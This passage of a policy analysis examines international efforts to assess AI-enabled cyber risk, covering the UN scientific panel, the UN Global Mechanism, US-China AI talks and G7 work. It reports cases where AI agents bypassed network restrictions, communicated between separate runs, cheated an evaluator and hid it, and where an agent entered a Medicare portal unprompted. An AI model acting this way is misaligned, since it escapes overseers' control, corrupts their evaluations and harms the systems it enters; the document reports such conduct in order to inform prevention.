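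The resolution excludes military AI from the panel's work, and this limit became stricter during the negotiations. A UN General Assembly draft from June 2025 mentioned the non-military domain only in describing an earlier agreement. In the draft of 17 July, the panel's own activities "are limited to the non-military domain", and the final text kept this wording. The panel can study ransomware gangs and runaway agents, but an intelligence service's preparations to sabotage a power grid are near or beyond this limit. The Assembly does sometimes ask scientists to study war. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* describes a group that will report in 2027 on what a nuclear war would do to people, the climate and agriculture.

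In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 panel members the Secretary-General had recommended. The United States insisted on a vote, which was 117 to 2 in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the UN record of the meeting, the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said helped to manage a large state-owned bank. The UK voted in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

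The members serve as individuals, so two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's opposition, alongside two Chinese members. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

On 1 July, less than five months after the appointments, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on topics from jobs to child safety. According to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. The panel reported that attacks on widely used AI coding agents had succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time in some tests. It also warned that countries in the global South are more exposed because they rely on foreign software and have fewer means of limiting the damage.

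Two pages cover the hacking skills of the newest models. They describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program. Automated tools had run the faulty FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the flaw. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year.

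In those pages, the panel reports a 1,000 per cent surge in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser, from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, but those figures amount to a rise of at least 1,300 per cent. More importantly, the Firefox count comes from Mozilla, which makes the browser, and much of the rest comes from Anthropic, which makes the model. The panel acknowledges this dependence in general terms, noting that government experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share.

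The panel also listed seven examples of areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including biological and chemical misuse. The list does not include the harm done by AI-enabled cyber attacks, although the Paris Peace Forum considers this one of the largest gaps in the evidence. A government that read only the UN report might think the question of how much harm these attacks do is closer to settled than it is.

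### A brief written in two months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made its most direct contribution to a shared view of AI-cyber risk with *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face intrusion. It was published on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI named itself as the source of the intrusion. The panel drew on disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. It found that the agents had got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating.

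The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The "more insidious" one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety rules. Better network security would address the first problem, but the second would remain even on a well-protected network, because a more capable agent might find another way out.

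As a shared assessment, the brief explains well what happened and why, but it does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. That may be the right choice when the evidence comes from a handful of incidents. The panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It also made no recommendations, although it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider.

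### Independence, reach and speed

| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Authors chosen by an elected bureau from nominations | A chair, a writing team and over 100 experts, with advisers named by governments | 40 members recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the General Assembly |
| Governments' control of the text | They approve the summary line by line | Their advisers comment, and the experts decide | None |
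| Reach | 195 governments | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | All 193 UN members created it, and 117 voted for its members |
| Speed | Five to nine years between full assessments | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs in as little as two months |

Neither AI body lets governments edit its conclusions, so both can publish quickly and include points that a government would rather leave out. However, no government has accepted the conclusions as a result. When the UN's cyber forum met in New York less than three weeks after the preliminary report, delegates still named very different threats. It was too soon to judge the report's effect fairly, but the panel's procedure doesn't require delegates to take the report into account or explain why they disagree with it.

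The UN panel has a wider reach than the safety report, and countries without an AI industry have more reason to regard it as theirs. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, repeated the bloc's call for their fair inclusion in AI governance and regretted that the panel's members had to be put to a vote. The safety report covers a narrower subject and has had more time to develop its methods. The United States backed neither in 2026, although most of the companies with the best evidence are American.

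The two bodies also overlap, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Bengio leads one and helps to lead the other, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the safety report, including for the idea that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because if they wait for clear evidence, they may act too late.

### Agreement on research in Singapore

Experts can also agree on research priorities, a narrower question than the size of a risk. In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to decide which problems in AI safety research are most urgent. The contributors included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei, and researchers from British, Japanese, South Korean and Chinese public institutes. They published the result in July as the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which does not cover policy.

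Its priorities on cyber misuse are specific:

- a better understanding of how attackers might use AI, and harder tests of models' hacking skills
- AI tools that favour defenders, and faster patching, including for critical infrastructure
- ways to detect groups of AI agents that are carrying out an attack together
- tests of what an open-weight model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it to cause harm
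- shared reporting of serious incidents

The participants argued that competitors give up little by reaching this kind of agreement. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash makes people afraid to fly with anyone. Similarly, an AI incident in one country can damage trust in the technology everywhere. The participants made an exception for research that involves sensitive intellectual property.

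The comparison with aviation safety works well for incident reports and for thresholds that mark a model as dangerous, but less well for some of the other priorities. Boeing loses nothing when an Airbus plane lands safely, but an intelligence agency loses access when a foreign ministry patches its software faster. Whoever runs a harder hacking test also learns which model would make the better weapon. Companies may therefore find the whole list easy to support, but their governments may have more to lose from parts of it.

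### Can experts bring rival states together?

In a 1992 article on epistemic communities, the American political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts influence governments. These communities are networks of specialists who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas argued that leaders turn to these specialists when an issue is technical and they are unsure what their own interests require. If members of one network advise several governments, those governments may come to see their interests in similar ways. In a standard example, scientists and officials who agreed on the damage that certain industrial gases did to the ozone layer helped bring about the 1987 treaty limiting those gases.

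Specialists in AI and security meet only some of these conditions. They increasingly use the same tests, and in Singapore they agreed on what to study. But they disagree sharply on policy, for example over whether to publish model weights. Some governments are also quite sure of their interests, which makes them less likely to ask experts to define them. The US Treasury Secretary, for instance, called keeping the American lead in AI "of utmost importance". Governments have had less time to form a view on AI agents that break into systems without being told to, so by Haas's reasoning experts should have more influence there.

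Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control, published in the same journal issue, describes a closer parallel because it concerns two hostile powers with secrets to protect. Around 1960 a group of American strategists and scientists argued that both superpowers would be safer if neither could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. Missile defences could upset this balance, since a country that felt protected might be tempted to attack. The group first persuaded American officials, and some of its members joined the Kennedy administration. Its ideas then reached Soviet scientists and officials through private conferences and, later, formal talks. The Soviet premier still supported missile defences in 1967, but the two countries signed a treaty limiting them in 1972.

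Adler's history supports a modest version of the claim that experts can bring rivals together. The experts started out on one side, not as a neutral international body. They won over their own government, then found listeners on the other side who had their own reasons to agree, including the cost of an arms race. This took about twelve years. Both countries could also use satellites to check for large radars and missile sites, but satellites cannot detect whether a government has kept a software flaw secret.

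This suggests watching what experts do after they return home from an international meeting. Two Tsinghua University professors, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, helped steer the Singapore meeting. Xue has also chaired a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, which gives the group's ideas a way to reach that government. The two Americans on the UN panel may find it harder to get their own government's attention, since it voted against their appointment.

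### Secret facts that change within months

The climate panel relies on public evidence that remains valid for years. Much of the important evidence about cyber risk is not public and changes quickly. States hide their best exploits, companies hold the records of misuse, and a model's test score may be out of date before a reviewer has read the first draft. A critic could conclude that an expert report on this subject will be either shallow or obsolete.

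Secrecy did not prevent the nuclear experts from making their case. They did not have to publish the design of a warhead to explain why vulnerable missiles tempt both sides to strike first. Similarly, experts can show without classified intelligence that a hospital is in danger if it installs patches a month after attackers have learned to exploit the flaw. Public sources are enough to establish how harm comes about and who is exposed. Experts' estimates of how likely a state is to attack are much less reliable, because that depends on plans and exploits they cannot see.

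Expert reports can partly solve the problem of speed by separating findings that change slowly from those that change quickly. The time a country's hospitals take to install a patch may change little from one year to the next, so an annual report can cover it. The skill of the best model changes within months, so it belongs in a dated update. Experts can also check some company claims later, because the best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months. A laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo that cannot test a closed model today can probably test a similar open-weight model within the year, though attackers will also have it by then.

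Publishing quickly does not help when a company has not disclosed the facts. The UN panel's brief on runaway agents came out three days before the public learned of the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI had known about for more than a month. A panel working from published disclosures could not have included the case, although it was another example of what the brief described.

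## Negotiated texts and direct talks between governments

A government can ignore scientists' writing about AI and hacking more easily than it can disown text its own diplomats negotiated. Such negotiations take place at the United Nations, where every member has a say, and in direct talks between the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI companies. In both settings, officials start from their own view of a threat and end with wording the others will accept. Estimates of the threat's likelihood and severity rarely remain in the final text.

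### From expert groups to a permanent forum

From 2004, the UN convened six successive groups of government experts on cyber security, each with members from 15 to 25 countries. Two ended without agreeing on a report. The most lasting result is a list of eleven voluntary norms from 2015. Under these, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure, attack its emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts. Two working groups open to every UN member followed, from 2019 to 2021 and from 2021 to 2025.

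EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* states that the second working group had no mandate to deal with AI. The group's final report of July 2025 found that AI models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity. That finding does not include the size of the change, so a government reading it could expect 5 per cent more attacks or five times as many.

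The same report established the Global Mechanism, which has no end date. It holds a full session every year and has two thematic groups, one for specific cyber problems and one for helping countries build their skills and institutions. A conference in the fifth year will review how it works. The temporary groups had to agree on a text before their time ran out, and EU Cyber Direct attributes their results to that pressure. It adds that making the process permanent removes the deadline but not the disagreement.

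### What the first session settled

Delegates could not agree on an agenda when they met to organise the Mechanism in March 2026. The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, spent the following months looking for a compromise. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening meeting on 20 July, records that delegates adopted a single agenda for the 2026 and 2027 sessions without objection. This is the main agreement that EU Cyber Direct reports from the week. Delegates still disagreed about who should appoint the people running the thematic groups.

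Delegates mostly described the danger of AI and said how they wanted to discuss it. The Netherlands expected AI agents to speed up threats that language models had already made worse, such as convincing phishing messages and the discovery of zero-days. New Zealand pointed out that other UN bodies already deal with AI, and wanted the Mechanism to concentrate on "building shared understanding of the implications of AI for cybersecurity". That would make a shared assessment one of the Mechanism's main tasks, but New Zealand did not suggest who should write it.

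Egypt came closest to proposing a working method. According to the United Nations transcript of the third meeting, its delegate wanted the thematic groups to work through real cases with a pool of experts acceptable to all states, and said that discussing threats without such experts would be "a waste of time". Kiribati asked that each threat lead to a concrete step when the groups first meet, from 7 to 11 December 2026.

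States have not settled which experts may take part. In the first round of applications, 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to attend the full sessions were refused, because a single government can block an applicant without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct notes that many of them run networks, respond to incidents or research threats. López spoke to the eight governments that had objected, and none changed its position. Some delegations believe the thematic groups can invite a wider range of experts than the full sessions because they are informal. Others want the same restrictions to apply to every meeting, which would exclude many people with first-hand experience of AI-enabled attacks from the discussions about them.

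López also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. A shared chair could carry evidence from one forum to the other, for example by arranging for the same experts to brief both. But sharing a chair could also help states that would rather not discuss AI-enabled hacking in either forum, since each forum can refer the subject to the other.

### Why the texts list threats without ranking them

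The Mechanism takes every decision by consensus, so any state can block a text by objecting. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 1 in 100 chance of objecting to a particular sentence, that sentence would have only a 14 per cent chance of being accepted. The real odds are better, because allies tend to object together and diplomats reword a sentence until the objections stop, though rewording usually makes the sentence vaguer.

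A ranking is especially hard to agree on. If a draft put ransomware first and damage to undersea cables fifth, Kiribati, which depends on very few cables, would have good reason to object. Moving cables to the top would upset a country whose hospitals have just paid a ransom. An unranked list avoids this problem because adding a threat that worries one country doesn't demote another's. In July, Egypt argued that all countries have an equal right to see their priorities in the discussion.

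The consensus rule also removes some threats from the text altogether. Iran, some of whose concerns never reached the agreed reports, asked López to compile every threat that states had named, starting from a summary by the chair of the first working group. A reader of a consensus text therefore cannot tell whether a threat is missing because it is trivial or because one government refused to have it mentioned. A chair's summary can report views that only some states hold, which makes it more informative, but governments can disown it more easily because only the chair has approved it.

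The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group whose members include Microsoft and Cisco, argues against the rule. Its *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) predicts "lowest-common-denominator agreements" and expects policies that would substantially reduce cyber risk to be extremely difficult to adopt. The companies would like more influence in the forum themselves, but the trouble over the agenda and the blocked applicants supports their argument.

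The main argument for consensus is that nobody enforces UN cyber texts, so they matter only if the states concerned have accepted them. A majority could have passed a strong statement on AI-enabled attacks over the objections of the United States, China and Russia, but it would most need to change the behaviour of those three states. For example, outvoting the United States on the UN's AI panel did not win its support for the panel.

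Voting has also split the UN's work on this subject before. In 2018 the Assembly passed two rival resolutions, one backed by Russia and the other by the United States, and as a result a working group and an expert group discussed the same questions in parallel. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the July session that states had regularly found consensus on cyber security even when relations were otherwise poor. For example, states agreed to create the Mechanism while several of its members were at war.

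Consensus therefore works reasonably well for a contact list or a rule of conduct, which is of little use unless the important states accept it. It works badly for estimating risk, because the estimates that are unwelcome to some governments may be the most valuable.

### A treaty or the norms that already exist

Consensus also lets governments that do not want a treaty block one. The Russian expert association NAIIS reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements in July. The association wants these agreements to draw on Russia's concept of a UN convention on international information security. It argues that binding rules would help protect supply chains and stop the spread of malicious software and hardware.

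The European Union wants states to carry out what they have already agreed before adding anything new. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* describes the EU's plan for the eight existing confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that make states less likely to misread one another. One of these is a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during an incident.

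Supporters of a treaty can point out that breaking a voluntary norm has few consequences. The norms have covered critical infrastructure since 2015, yet the United States and China each accuse the other of hacking into such systems to prepare for sabotage. A treaty would at least make a proven violation a breach of law.

But a treaty would not make violations easier to prove, since intelligence agencies would still keep their software flaws secret. A convention on information security in Russia's broad sense could also give governments a legal argument for censorship. Treaties also take a long time. The Assembly voted in 2019 to start work on a convention against cybercrime, and states could not sign it until October 2025, at a ceremony in Vietnam. More than 70 signed, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which considers the convention too broad and open to abuse by authoritarian governments.

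Crime was also the easier subject because a government can promise to prosecute criminals without giving up its own hackers, while a treaty on state operations would require it to give them up. For the same reason, Russia's proposal is unlikely to win the required consensus soon, and the practical choice is between the existing norms and no progress.

The norms do not fit AI agents very well, because they were written for states that act deliberately. The norm on territory applies only when a state knows what is happening on its territory. OpenAI itself did not know about the Medicare intrusion when it happened, so the American government can hardly have broken the norm. States could agree on how the norm applies once a company discovers such an intrusion. For instance, they could agree that the company's government should make sure the victim hears about it within days.

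The two camps disagree about a treaty but are closer on practical matters. Russia wants to improve the contact directory and hold cyber exercises under UN auspices. The EU also wants to make better use of the directory and supports simulation exercises. Governments could simulate an attack in which one country's AI agent breaks into another country's hospital without needing a treaty or a new norm. The exercise would quickly show which governments have a contact who responds.

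### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China recognised the need for official talks on AI in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

Analysts partly blame the choice of delegates. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) describes the Americans as technical experts and the Chinese as political and foreign policy officials, and reports that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American side, led by officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, as generalists too. The two accounts may differ only on what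 makes someone an expert, since an official can know a great deal about technology policy without ever having tested a model.

The governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China treated the talks as another way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing national security risks. A meeting that produces little except goodwill would therefore be a fair success by China's standard but a failure by the United States'.

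In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments' talks in Geneva did not continue after the change of government in Washington two months later.

MacCarthy and Schonander think Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived interest in official talks. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from groups outside government. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. China presented this as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society found no parallel American statement in the weeks that followed, so for a time the public knew of the agreement mainly from China's announcement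 and American remarks to reporters.

Over the summer each government worked out what it wanted to discuss. Sources briefed on the planning told Reuters that Washington hoped to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyber attacks, and had floated the idea that American and Chinese AI companies should "police themselves" and share information. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, adds that Washington planned to complain that Chinese companies were training models on American models' answers. In China, a blog linked to state media insisted that any limits on the strongest models apply equally to both countries, and the internet regulator warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks".

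The last point matters because a regulator in Beijing made it shortly after the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the runaway agents were American. By then, both governments had acknowledged a danger that neither could attribute to the other's espionage.

### One agreement under two names

Officials discussed AI again at trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. On 26 September, after the visit, both governments announced what the leaders had agreed. An Associated Press report, carried as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), lists an AI dialogue, a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on crisis communications between the two militaries. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same account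 of the dialogue and the channel. The American version is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts one after the other:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
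| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", a term most researchers reserve for a system far more capable than any human. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that the two governments had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text does not use it, so the public statements do not match even on whether the governments agreed on a name for the subject.

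Diplomats often let each side use its own words for the same thing. This would be harmless if everyone remembered that the words mean the same thing, but it could cause trouble in an emergency. An official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing call about an agent like the one in the Medicare case could argue that the agent was nothing like a superintelligence.

### What would set off an alert

Bessent expects each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. The public statements do not define "serious", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also do not specify who staffs the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical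 failure for an attack.

The threshold for an alert determines which of the 2026 incidents would be covered. A rule based on serious harm would probably leave out the Medicare intrusion, while a rule based on an agent entering a foreign government's system without permission would include it. The second rule is easier to apply early, because investigators usually know what an agent entered before they know what damage it did. It would also produce more alerts, and a government that receives one every week may stop reading them carefully.

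The phrase "its models" is also ambiguous. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese open-weight model and use it against an American hospital, China's government has no records of the attack and may not regard the model as its responsibility. The channel works better for models that run on their developers' own servers.

Even there, a government can pass on only what it knows. If the Medicare agent had entered a Chinese ministry's systems instead, a direct line between the two governments would not have helped until OpenAI discovered the intrusion. The channel would work much better if each country also required its developers to report such intrusions promptly.

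Earlier hotlines suggest that such channels are most useful when both sides want to avoid a misunderstanding, and much less useful when one of them wants to show its anger. The United States and Russia set up a channel for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The channel delivered the warning but could not make Russia accept it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

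A government could also use an alert to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident. For example, it could break into a rival's power grid and then report that a company's research agent had escaped. The alert would therefore need to include information the recipient could check, such as the technical details that emergency response teams already exchange. These details would help the recipient find and close the intruder's access even if it did not believe the explanation.

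### What came of the November meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list those subjects. A week after the speech, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange they had promised for November.

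Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition". The quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which is a weak source because BigGo Finance is an aggregator. The article also quotes Trump the same day opposing strong regulation.

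The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding about military AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a single sentence he gave two versions of it: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The difference is large for cyber operations, because a military network that automatically cuts off an intruder within a second would break the first version but not the second.

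Neither version would have done much to prevent the espionage campaign of 2025, in which people still chose Claude's targets. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate exchange on AI due in November.

Three days before the meeting, the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter that left the dispute over the restrictions unresolved. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. The leaders' next chance to talk is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

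### How to run the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts, without bargaining. The experts would compare how they test models for a short list of dangers: help with hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could wreck critical infrastructure. They would leave out chip exports, access to American models and China's practice of publishing model weights. Each country would then decide for itself what to do, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as their example because each president promised something his country already wanted to do.

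They reject two proposals that are more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations and other dangers. The governments have since moved partway towards Triolo's idea, with a crisis channel but no red lines.

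The narrow approach fits the low trust between the two governments, and it can help when one of them underestimates a danger. In the earlier example of two states with connected networks, a state that learned its yearly chance of a break-in was 30 per cent instead of 10 would secure its systems in its own interest. Parallel action does not help when each state would gain from paying for protection only if the other also paid. In those cases, each state's promise must depend on the other's, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to exclude that kind of bargain from the talks.

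Asia Society is more concerned with who would be in the room. Its paper argues that in both countries the people who can test a model lack authority, while the people with authority cannot test one. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The table simplifies its account of who does what:

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, and the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
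| Assessing foreign hackers | NSA and other intelligence agencies | Ministry of State Security |
| Controlling what companies release | No settled owner | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Talking to the other side | Treasury, with the State Department | Foreign ministry, or a vice premier |

CAISI has the most experience of testing leading models, but companies work with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. Bessent has influence with the president but only a small staff for AI. In China the natural counterpart to CAISI is CnAISDA, a network of institutes that runs no tests of its own. China's foreign ministry can negotiate principles but cannot give orders to the security services or the military.

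On this account, even a sincere agreement between the two presidents could fail because nobody has the job of carrying it out. Asia Society expects that building a durable arrangement will take at least one or two years, with technical channels between testers, political oversight and a few narrow measures to build confidence. It suggests that biological and nuclear dangers may be easier to start with than cyber attacks. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological or nuclear weapons, but both use hacking themselves, and recent Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure have made cyber attacks an especially sensitive subject.

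Whether the talks need testers is debatable. Testers would make the talks more productive, but they could also reveal more. If a Chinese evaluator asks for access to an American model to judge its safety, the request is scientifically reasonable, but officials in Washington are likely to see it as an attempt to obtain technology. One way to avoid this is to begin with open-weight models, which both sides can test without asking for access.

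Some observers doubt that any format will achieve much. Triolo, who favours the talks, expected the first meeting to settle little beyond basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that distrust could hold back even limited technical exchanges. The two governments also have a poor record on cyber promises. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the agreement.

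That history is a strong argument against relying on promises about espionage, which both governments find useful. It is a weaker argument against an arrangement for runaway agents, which neither government wants in its own networks or the other's. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Reuters that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start, even if the results were limited. Trying also carries little risk, provided that neither government spends less on its own defences because a dialogue exists.

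China would like the results of its talks with the United States to apply more widely. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". MacCarthy and Schonander can imagine other countries joining a technical exchange later. Those countries may object if China and the United States have already settled the definitions.

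### Smaller groups

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, can agree much faster than the UN. If each member again had a 1 in 100 chance of objecting to a sentence, the sentence would survive 93 per cent of the time. In 2023 the group took about five months to write a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which includes testing models for dangers such as offensive cyber capabilities. In 2025 a G7 expert group on cyber risks to finance published a statement on how AI could help both people attacking banks and people defending them. Most of the companies with the best evidence are based in G7 countries, so the group could within months set a common format for reporting incidents. But China is not a member, and a format that left out Chinese developers, who make the leading open-weight models, would miss a growing share of misuse. A US-led coalition to shape AI rules,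 an idea raised around the G7's 2026 summit, would have the same limitation, and China might see it as the exclusive rule-making it objects to.

Groups that include both the United States and China have agreed on less. Both countries signed the Carolina Principles at a G20 meeting on innovation in early September, but Chen says the principles are meant to discourage new AI-specific rules. Before the Shenzhen summit, a Chinese official announced that APEC's members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Almost any government can support safe and responsible use without changing its estimate of any risk. For urgent technical work, such as a common reporting form, the G7 is probably the better place to start, as long as its members write the form so that a Chinese or Brazilian response team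 could use it without joining the group.

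## What a joint assessment would contain and how it could lead to prevention

A common incident-reporting form, such as one written by the G7, would only collect facts. To use those facts for prevention, governments also need a document that quantifies a few dangers, shows where its authors disagree and sets out who will act if the numbers get worse. No such document exists for AI-related cyber risk, although researchers, companies and international bodies have proposed most of its parts.

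### The parts of the assessment

The first step in a joint assessment is to choose which dangers to cover. The World Internet Conference suggests that countries start with a few areas, including AI agents, hacking and fraud, and critical systems. Its own report leaves out military uses, as does the UN panel. That makes it easier for governments to take part, but it could exclude preparations to sabotage a power grid as well as missiles and drones. One solution is to define events by their effects, for example "an intrusion stops emergency care at ten or more hospitals in one country for at least 24 hours". Spies, criminals and runaway AI agents could all cause this, and investigators can confirm that it happened without knowing who did it or whether they used AI. But a list of precisely defined events can miss what actually happens. Hardly anyone in early 2026 would have listed a research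 agent breaking into a health statistics portal, so the assessment also needs a way to include events that aren't on the list.

A joint assessment would also contain common terms. Microsoft's policy framework *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for "compatible taxonomies" and common fields for incident reports. Compatible taxonomies are easier to agree on than identical ones. China, for example, could go on counting harmful content as a security problem, as long as it reported those cases separately from intrusions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard terms for nuclear incidents, which let other countries understand a report at once. But the country where a nuclear accident happens rates its severity, and Japan took a month to raise the 2011 Fukushima accident from its initial rating of level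 4 to level 7, the highest. For AI incidents, other participants should be free to publish their own ratings.

A short list of indicators would show whether the danger is growing. INTAiC's planned index names suitable kinds of evidence, and five measures could cover most of the path from a flaw to a loss:

- how many days hospitals take to install an urgent patch
- how soon after a patch a working exploit appears
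- how far the best open-weight model gets on a fixed hacking test
- how often agents enter outside systems without instructions
- how much hospitals lose to ransomware

The World Internet Conference adds that testers should state their test conditions and separate what a model can do from the risk that remains with safeguards on. People often improve an indicator without improving what it measures. For example, a health ministry could lower its reported average patching time by leaving out its oldest machines. A fixed test also becomes too easy over time, so testers would have to run the old and new versions side by side temporarily to keep the series continuous.

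Each likelihood estimate would be a numerical range with a separate statement of confidence, such as "between 10 and 60 per cent a year, low confidence, because the evidence is a handful of incidents". Authors who fear being wrong will be tempted to make the range so wide that no outcome could contradict it.

American intelligence agencies record dissent in their joint estimates. In October 2002, most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau correctly objected that the evidence did not make a compelling case, but the government left this objection out of the version it published. A joint assessment of AI-related cyber risks should therefore include any dissent beside the finding it disputes in every version, including the summary. Governments could abuse the right to dissent by objecting to everything, so a dissenting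 body should have to give its own estimate and explain what would change its view.

Rice and Lindsey Curtet recommend that rules on AI include sunset clauses and mandatory reviews. Estimates in a joint assessment could also have expiry dates. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by just over half in three months, so a test result might expire after three months. A figure for hospital patching might expire after a year. Renewing the estimates would require permanent staff, and a government that expects an embarrassing new figure may prefer to let the old one lapse.

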